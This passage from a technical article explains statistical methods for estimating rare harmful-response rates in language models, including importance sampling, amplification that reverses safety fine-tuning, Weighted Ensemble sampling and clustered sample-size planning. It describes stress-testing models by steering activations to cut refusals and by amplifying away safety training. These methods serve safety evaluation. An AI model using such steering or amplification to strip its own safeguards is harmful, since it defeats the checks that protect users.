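Extrapolation needs an elicitation probability for each prompt, and these probabilities can be too low to estimate by counting harmful responses. In the same study, Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with its most likely words, but to 74% at least once when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each.

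Importance sampling can estimate such a rate with fewer responses. The tester alters the model so that it fails often, samples from the altered model, and gives each response a weight that undoes the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes response x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model writes it. After k responses from the altered model, the estimated failure rate of the original model is

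P̂ = (1/k) × Σ w_i h_i, where w_i = p(x_i)/q(x_i),

and h_i is 1 if response i is a failure and 0 if it isn't. If the altered model writes a particular failure 1,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions, provided the altered model can write every failure that the original can. The tester also needs the probabilities that both models assign to each response, which developers of commercial models rarely give to outsiders.

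Angell and colleagues added a fixed vector to the internal activations of five small open models, which made the models refuse less often. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted responses with a direct count from 10,000 ordinary ones. The two mostly agreed, and the researchers report that this method, importance sampling, matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

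This check is weakest at the lowest rates because the comparison leaves out requests with no failures in the direct count. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of showing a failure in 10,000 responses, and when it does, the directly counted rate is at least ten times too high. Some of the weighted estimates are far lower, down to 5 in a trillion for one request, and could not be confirmed by counting failures in any practical number of responses.

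### Two kinds of effective sample size

Very unequal weights make an estimate imprecise, because a few responses then determine most of it. The usual measure of this is another effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw²,

where both sums run over the sampled failures. If all the weights are equal, n_eff is the number of failures. If nine failures have a weight of 0.0001 and a tenth has a weight of 0.01, it is only 1.2. The relative standard error of the estimated rate is roughly 1/√n_eff, which is 10% for 100 equally weighted failures and 92% for the ten unequal ones.

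The effective sample size for clustered data, n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], corrects for correlation between equally weighted observations. The formula for weights corrects for unequal weights but assumes the observations are independent. It therefore gives an n_eff of 1,000 for a thousand equally weighted failures at one prompt, even though they are a single observation for a claim about prompts in general. When observations are both unequally weighted and correlated, multiplying the two design effects gives a rough correction.

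An estimate with a high n_eff can also be badly wrong. Suppose a model fails in two ways at a given prompt, with probabilities of 1 in 100,000 for form A and 9 in 100,000 for form B. The altered model produces form A in 10% of its responses but form B in only 1 in 100,000. In 1,000 responses, the tester sees about 100 failures of form A, each with a weight of 0.0001, and estimates a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. An n_eff of 100 suggests an error of about 10%, but the true rate is 10 in 100,000, ten times the estimate.

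In 99% of runs, form B does not appear and the estimate is too low. In the other 1%, form B appears with a weight of 9 and raises the estimate to about 0.9%, which is 90 times too high. The estimator is unbiased because its average over many repetitions is correct, but a tester who runs it once will almost always underestimate the rate.

### Extrapolating back from an amplified model

Safety fine-tuning makes a model less likely to choose the words that lead to failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reverses that change by an amount set by a number α. The fine-tuned model is at α = −1, and the model before fine-tuning is at α = 0. Values above 0 push the word probabilities further in the same direction until failures are common.

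The logarithm of the failure rate often rises in a nearly straight line as α increases, before it levels off. ALE picks a value α* near the top of the straight part, using a preliminary scan that needs no grading. The tester then grades one batch of 1,024 responses at α* and extrapolates back down:

P̂(α) = P̂(α*) × e^((α − α*)s).

ALE gets the slope s from the same batch by calculating how quickly each failing response's log-probability changes with α and averaging the results.

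In the paper's main example, a model is supposed to compare secret tokens safely, but 124 of 1,024 responses failed at α* = 4.5. If the slope were 1.7, the estimated failure rates would be about 6 in 100,000 before fine-tuning and 1 in 100,000 after it. A 10% error in that slope would change the lower estimate by a factor of 2.5, because the line is extrapolated back 5.5 units.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. They put the method's lower limit at about 1 in 100,000, a rate that can take hundreds of thousands of responses to count directly. ALE used about 3,300 responses per batch, including the ungraded scan.

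The 41 estimates come from only 21 graded batches because one batch usually gives rates for both versions of a model. Those two estimates share any error in the slope. All the models were fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B, tested on fixed coding prompts, so the study counts as only one observation for a claim about how well ALE works on other base models.

ALE gives no estimate when more than half of the amplified responses fail, so the 41 also exclude a pair of models for which this happened. Without that rule, ALE would have overestimated the two rates by factors of 11 and 71. Reichherzer and colleagues added the rule after collecting the direct count for this pair.

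Amplification can miss a form of failure. In one of the study's coding tasks, none of the failing programs in the direct count appeared among the amplified failures. Importance sampling on ALE's own batch and with a separately chosen amplification gave estimates that were 1.3% and 1.6% of the directly counted rate, respectively. ALE's extrapolation gave 1.31 times the counted rate, but it also used only failures that the amplified model wrote, so its accuracy here may be partly luck.

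In a separate experiment, the researchers amplified the models more strongly and used importance sampling to estimate 35 failure rates. The median error was a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was too low by a factor of 283. With weaker amplification, a single response had accounted for 99.1% of the estimate for that rate, and this response never appeared in the samples taken with stronger amplification.

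### Responses that share ancestors

Weighted Ensemble sampling changes how often a model continues each partial response, without changing the model itself. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method from physical simulations. The method pauses the responses at several checkpoints, groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure, and copies or drops some so that each group has about the same number. The weights of the resulting responses in each group add up to the group's original weight.

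Suppose a tester starts 1,000 responses with a weight of 0.001 each. At the first checkpoint, 990 look harmless and ten look as if they might end in failure. The program runs 500 continuations from each group, so each harmless continuation has a weight of 0.00198 and each suspicious one has a weight of 0.00002. If 50 of the suspicious continuations end in failure and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1%.

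All 50 failures descend from at most ten partial responses, and possibly from just one. They share their opening words, so they are correlated like responses to one prompt. Their weights are equal, so the weight formula gives an n_eff of 50 regardless of how many ancestors they have. A tester can measure the real uncertainty by repeating the whole procedure with new seeds and comparing the results, treating each complete run as one observation.

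Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the program groups the responses, but the grouping greatly affects its precision. They tested the method on a very small story-writing model that, given a certain opening, produced a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. They report results from 40 runs of 14,336 responses each. The table shows the standard deviation between runs and how many direct samples one sample from each method is worth. The study reports the direct-sample figures for the Weighted Ensemble versions, and the same calculation gives the figure for importance sampling.

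| Method | Standard deviation between runs, per 100,000 | Direct samples that one sample is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by internal activations, then by toxicity | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by toxicity alone | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped at random | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Importance sampling with Angell and colleagues' method | 3.72 | 0.62 |

Only the version that used internal activations beat direct sampling, and the error in a single run was still typically larger than the rate itself. Its average over the runs was within 5% of the reference rate. Such a close match is partly luck, because the reference rate comes from 13 failures in about a million responses and has an exact 95% interval of 0.66 to 2.1 per 100,000. The version with random grouping had by far the highest reported effective sample size, 4,085, but estimated a rate of zero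 in 91% of runs.

### One prompt and the average over prompts

Importance sampling, ALE and Weighted Ensemble sampling can all measure one prompt's failure rate, but that rate may be a poor estimate of the average over prompts. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 prompts cause a failure once in a million responses, and the remaining one causes a failure in 10% of responses. The average failure rate is about 0.01%. A tester who picks a prompt at random and measures it precisely will almost certainly report one in a million, which is 100 times too low.

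Measuring 100 random prompts gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, with a very narrow interval if the tester counts only the error within each prompt. The tester needs 2,995 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one of the dangerous ones, the same number needed to rule out a 0.1% rate by direct counting. Amplification reduces the work of measuring each prompt but not the number of prompts required.

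The rewordings that Angell and colleagues tested suggest that real prompts can differ this much. One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The estimated chance of a harmful response from Phi-4, another of the five models, was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the most harmful of its 25 rewordings. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, but harmful responses did appear sooner when the researchers directly sampled responses to the rewordings with the highest estimates.

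Some estimators sample prompts instead of responses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the chance that a random prompt makes a particular token (a word or part of one) the model's most likely next output. The model always outputs its most likely token here, so a given prompt triggers the event either every time or never.

| Method | Rate estimated in the published tests | Sampled level | Fixed levels |
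|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues' extrapolation | The worst prompt's rate, or the chance of any failure, among n prompts | Prompts | Model, topic, instructions that generated the prompts |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | One prompt's failure rate | Responses | Model, prompt |
| ALE | One prompt's failure rate, before and after fine-tuning | Responses | Both models, prompt |
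| Weighted Ensemble sampling | One prompt's failure rate | Responses, linked within each run | Model, prompt |
| Parulekar and Liu's estimators | Share of prompts that trigger a given token | Prompts | Model, distribution of prompts |

None of these methods samples training runs, so a developer who retrains the model has to estimate the rate again.

### Underestimates in comparisons of estimators

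The direction of an error matters as well as its size, because an estimate that is too low can lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Jones and colleagues found that their tail method usually erred toward caution. It underestimated the worst prompt's elicitation probability in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the simpler method that fits all the scores.

Liu and colleagues tested two versions of Weighted Ensemble sampling, Angell and colleagues' importance sampling, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to steer responses toward failure as the model writes them. They used harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, in five runs of 1,024 responses each. In two of the three categories in their main table, all four average estimates were below the direct count. The better Weighted Ensemble version fell short by about 15%, which could be chance, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo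 fell short by 54% and 79%. In the third category, where the true rate was about 0.25%, twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave zero in every run and importance sampling gave more than twice the true rate.

Changing the definition of a failure after collecting responses can also produce underestimates. In the story-writing task, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score needed to count as a failure and reused their existing responses. The two methods that steer toward failures had steered toward those that met the stricter definition, so they produced too few of the milder ones, and their estimates fell to about 40% of the true rate. The Weighted Ensemble estimates stayed within 15% of the true rate because those responses came from the unaltered model. A tester who changes the grader after using importance sampling may have to collect new responses.

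Parulekar and Liu found that two estimation methods erred in opposite directions. They studied models with one, two and four layers and events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over prompts often found no prompt that triggered the event, so it estimated the probability as zero. Quadratic logit decomposition, which splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method, which breaks the rare event into a series of more common steps, had less bias.

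Which method came out ahead depended on how the comparison penalized errors. Squared error on a logarithmic scale treats a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate alike. By that measure, Parulekar and Liu's method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. The Itakura–Saito loss, another common measure, is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

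for a true rate p and an estimate p̂. It gives a tenfold underestimate a penalty of 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate a penalty of only 1.4. Under penalties like this, quadratic logit decomposition could win because it errs on the high side. The loss is also infinite for an estimate of zero, so Parulekar and Liu propose a version that stays finite and lets the tester choose how much worse an underestimate is.

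A developer more worried about releasing a dangerous model than about delaying a safe one could reasonably choose the estimator that errs high. The developer could instead multiply a less biased estimate by a stated safety factor, which would give similar protection and let readers see the size of the margin.

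## Dividing a testing budget and reporting the result

Amplification reduces the effort needed to measure each prompt, but the tester still has to decide how many prompts to measure. The decisions are best made in a fixed order. The tester first sets the target rate and the upper bound the claim requires, then guesses a range for ρ, then chooses the number of clusters, and finally chooses the number of responses in each.

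### From the required bound to the number of clusters

The required bound depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A test record without failures must then shift the odds toward safety by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from 0.5% this way takes 915 independent trials without a failure, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% takes 9,204. A tester who only wants a 95% upper bound of 0.1% needs 2,995.

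Guessing a range for ρ is harder. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* recommends using ρ to plan studies with yes-or-no outcomes unless the proportion is very small, as the failure rate always is here. But when failures are rare, ρ is close to the chance that a prompt that has failed once will fail again, which a tester can roughly estimate.

The range for ρ determines the minimum number of prompts. Each prompt adds at most 1/ρ to the effective sample size, however many responses are sampled from it, so an effective sample size of 2,995 requires at least 600 prompts if ρ is 0.2 and about 1,500 if it is 0.5. Copas and Hooper (2021) derive the same kind of minimum for medical trials in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*, where with too few clusters, no number of patients per cluster is enough.

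### The best number of responses per prompt

Let c be the cost of obtaining a new prompt and s the cost of generating and grading one response. With m responses to each prompt, a budget B pays for B/(c + ms) prompts. Putting this into the variance formula for clustered responses gives

Var(p̂) = [p(1 − p)/B] × (c + ms) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m.

When the last two factors are multiplied out, the terms that depend on m are c(1 − ρ)/m, which falls as m grows, and sρm, which rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of responses is

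m = √[(c/s) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If a new prompt costs 20 times as much as a response and ρ is 0.2, this gives √80, or about 9. The table shows what a budget equal to the cost of 2,900 responses would buy.

| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Total responses | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 138 | 138 |
| 5 | 116 | 580 | 322 |
| 9 | 100 | 900 | 346 |
| 15 | 82 | 1,230 | 324 |
| 50 | 41 | 2,050 | 190 |

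Using 5 to 15 responses works nearly as well as using 9, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives a medical example in which each patient costs 60 and each measurement costs 10. The formula gives 3.74 measurements per patient. Rounding to four gives the lowest total cost, 8,400, but three would cost only 8,640. A single measurement per patient would bring the total to 12,180.

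If new prompts require no extra resources, as is usually the case for a developer with a large log of real requests, the best number of responses per prompt is one. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows this for a different statistic with the same variance structure.

The formula minimises variance, so it is only a rough guide for a tester who expects no failures and wants the lowest possible bound. With the same costs and ρ = 0.2, nine responses per prompt are still best if every failing prompt fails a fifth of the time. Under the beta-binomial model, the best number is about 17, because many prompts have very low failure rates that more repeats could reveal. If each prompt either always or never fails, one response is best. A tester can also choose a design by its risk of a wrong decision instead of its variance. *The effect of clustering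 on lot quality assurance sampling* sets limits on the chances of wrongly passing and wrongly failing, then compares the costs of designs that meet them.

### Training runs, wordings and graders

For a claim about a training recipe, the most expensive unit is the run. If each run gets its own random prompts, the best number of prompts per run is

N = √[(cost of a run/cost of a prompt) × V_prompt/V_run],

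and the best number of responses per prompt stays the same. *An overview of optimal designs under a given budget* covers medical trials with two and three levels of this kind.

Suppose a training run costs $200, a prompt $0.20 and a response $0.01, and the variance between runs is a tenth of the variance between prompts. The formula gives 100 prompts per run, with nine responses to each. Training and testing one model then costs $229, including $29 for testing, so $10,000 pays for 43 runs. Spending the same money on five runs with about 6,200 prompts each would make the standard error 2.7 times as large. Ruling out a 5% share of faulty runs would require 59 clean runs, at a cost of about $13,500.

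Studies differ on whether more wordings are worth paying for, because the main source of variance differs between tasks. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) simulated eight ways of dividing a budget for surveys in which language models play the respondents. Spending most of the budget on rewordings gave the highest power in nearly every setting. In Messing's safety test, wording hardly mattered. The graders agreed on most items, but their disagreements over a few borderline ones were the largest source of variance. Using three wordings and three graders instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the original cost.

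### Planning by the number of sources

When prompts come from shared sources, such as templates, as they often do, the tester has to decide how many sources to use as well as how many prompts. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether earlier results can predict how much precision a benchmark loses when its problems come from fewer sources. One dataset was GSM-Symbolic, which has 250 templates based on 100 school mathematics questions. Each simulated test used a small mathematics model's answers to 100 problems, and only the number of templates varied between tests.

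| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.65 | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.24 | 51% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, so its width did not reflect the lost precision. The correlation between problems from one template was about 0.74. With 20 templates, doubling the number of problems from each would have reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

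Sources mattered less in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Qiu used the public results of 129 systems and found a typical correlation within projects of 0.034. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. Using ten systems' results, Qiu predicted this increase to within 3% for a typical other system.

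On GSM-Symbolic, the textbook design effect understated the increase by 13% to 21% because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates, while the 100-template test used a large share of those available. Qiu's more accurate predictions accounted for the limited supply.

Both benchmarks measure ability, so their correlations are a poor guide to rare failures. But one result is relevant to safety tests that flag a prompt if any of several responses fails. Qiu counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. With ten templates, intervals widened by the estimated design effect contained the true score only 76% of the time, though the same correction worked well for single attempts.

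### Why small pilots estimate ρ poorly

A pilot provides one average per source for estimating the variation between sources, so a pilot with six sources provides only six numbers. On GSM-Symbolic, the central 90% of Qiu's prediction errors ran from −38% to +20% with six pilot questions and from −11% to +16% with 15.

Medical trials have the same difficulty. Lewis and Julious (2021), in *Sample sizes for cluster-randomised trials with continuous outcomes*, consider a pilot with four clusters of 20 patients and an estimated ρ of 0.05. The 95% interval for ρ runs from 0 to 0.20 by one standard method and from 0 to 0.58 by another. Doubling the number of clusters lowers the second upper limit to 0.28, while doubling the number of patients per cluster lowers it only to 0.51. In the simulations of *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?* (2015), sample sizes based on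 pilots tended to be too small and very imprecise unless the pilots were large. Simpson, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size calculations for pilot cluster-randomised controlled trial*, report that there is still no recommended guidance on the size of such pilots.

Rare failures make the problem worse. If the failure rate is 0.1%, a pilot with five responses to each of 30 prompts has at least an 86% chance of showing no failures, in which case it can't be used to estimate ρ. Earlier evaluations of similar models are a better source for the estimate if they recorded some failures of the same kind.

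### Planning with a pessimistic ρ

Choosing a ρ near the top of the plausible range is safer. The table compares three plans for reaching a bound of 0.1% with no failures, using the same costs as before. The last three columns show the bound each plan would give for different true values of ρ.

| Plan | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Cost, in responses | Bound if ρ = 0.2 | Bound if ρ = 0.5 | Bound if ρ = 1 |
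|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume ρ = 0.2 | 866 | 9 | 25,000 | 0.10% | 0.19% | 0.35% |
| Assume ρ = 0.5 | 1,797 | 5 | 45,000 | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| Assume ρ = 1 | 2,995 | 1 | 63,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The third plan costs 2.5 times as much as the first, but its bound doesn't depend on any guess about ρ.

Lewis and Julious object to planning with the upper limit of ρ because it can waste resources. Their example trial needs 50 clusters if ρ is exactly 0.05. Using the upper limit from the four-cluster pilot raises the number to between 150 and 400, depending on how the limit is calculated. They prefer to average the required sample size over the plausible values of ρ, which gives between 58 and 100 clusters.

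Since the required sample size rises linearly with ρ, averaging it over the plausible values of ρ is the same as planning with their mean. That is sensible for a trial that can tolerate somewhat low power. But a safety test planned this way would miss its required bound whenever the true ρ was above the mean. Copas and Hooper advise choosing a design that is adequate across the whole plausible range, which suits a safety claim better. Van Breukelen and Candel (2021), in *Maximin design of cluster randomized trials with heterogeneous costs and variances*, similarly look for the design that does best in the worst case.

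### What public reports leave out

A reader can't check any of this unless the report gives the counts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result gave both an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harmful output, and none of the documents described how the observations depended on one another. This was a preliminary review by one author at a security company, and the documents date from 2023 to May 2025. Some reporting has improved since then. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gave the number of flagged coding tasks and the total.

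*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 claims about models made smaller to run more cheaply, and it also found missing details to be a problem: five of the claims could not be assessed from what had been reported.

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, to be completed for each model and each category of harm. The fields include the unit, exact counts, responses per prompt, ρ, the effective sample size, bounds with and without clustering, and how often the test finds failures in a model known to be dangerous. The template has no field for grader error or for levels above the prompt, and both can change the result.

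Reports should also include the number of failures on each prompt. *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation* passes on the same advice to medical researchers, who often can't plan a trial because earlier trials didn't publish event rates for each cluster.

### A completed report

The following report is for an invented evaluation based on the second plan above, rounded up to 1,800 prompts. It adapts Kaur's template and adds the missing fields.

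| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The released model helps with phishing emails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 responses to such requests |
| Population | English requests for phishing emails in September's log |
| Method | Requests sent as users wrote them, with no added jailbreaks |
| Unit | Response |
| Fixed levels | One model from one training run, one month, one grader |
| Sampled levels | 1,800 requests drawn at random, 9,000 responses |
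| Responses per prompt | 5 |
| Failures flagged | 0 responses, on 0 prompts |
| ρ and its origin | 0.5, assumed; prompts that failed on the previous model failed again in 31% of fresh responses |
| Effective sample size | 3,000 |
| 95% upper bound, ignoring clusters | 0.033% |
| 95% upper bound, with clusters | 0.10% (0.17% if ρ = 1) |
| Grader error | Caught 90 of 100 known failures; 95% lower limit 84% |
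| Upper bound after grader error | 0.12% (0.20% if ρ = 1) |
| Claim supported | Fewer than 1 in 800 responses, if ρ is at most 0.5 |
| Not covered | Jailbreaks, other languages, later months, retrained models |

The grader flagged nothing, so false positives can't have affected the count, but it may have missed some failures. Dividing the clustered bound by 0.84 allows for this, provided that the 100 known failures resemble those the model would produce. The clustered bound and the 0.84 are both 95% limits, and either could be wrong, so the overall confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

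The evaluation narrowly fails to support the original claim of 1 in 1,000 because the plan did not account for grader error. With the same grader and ρ, the tester would have needed about 2,150 prompts to support it.
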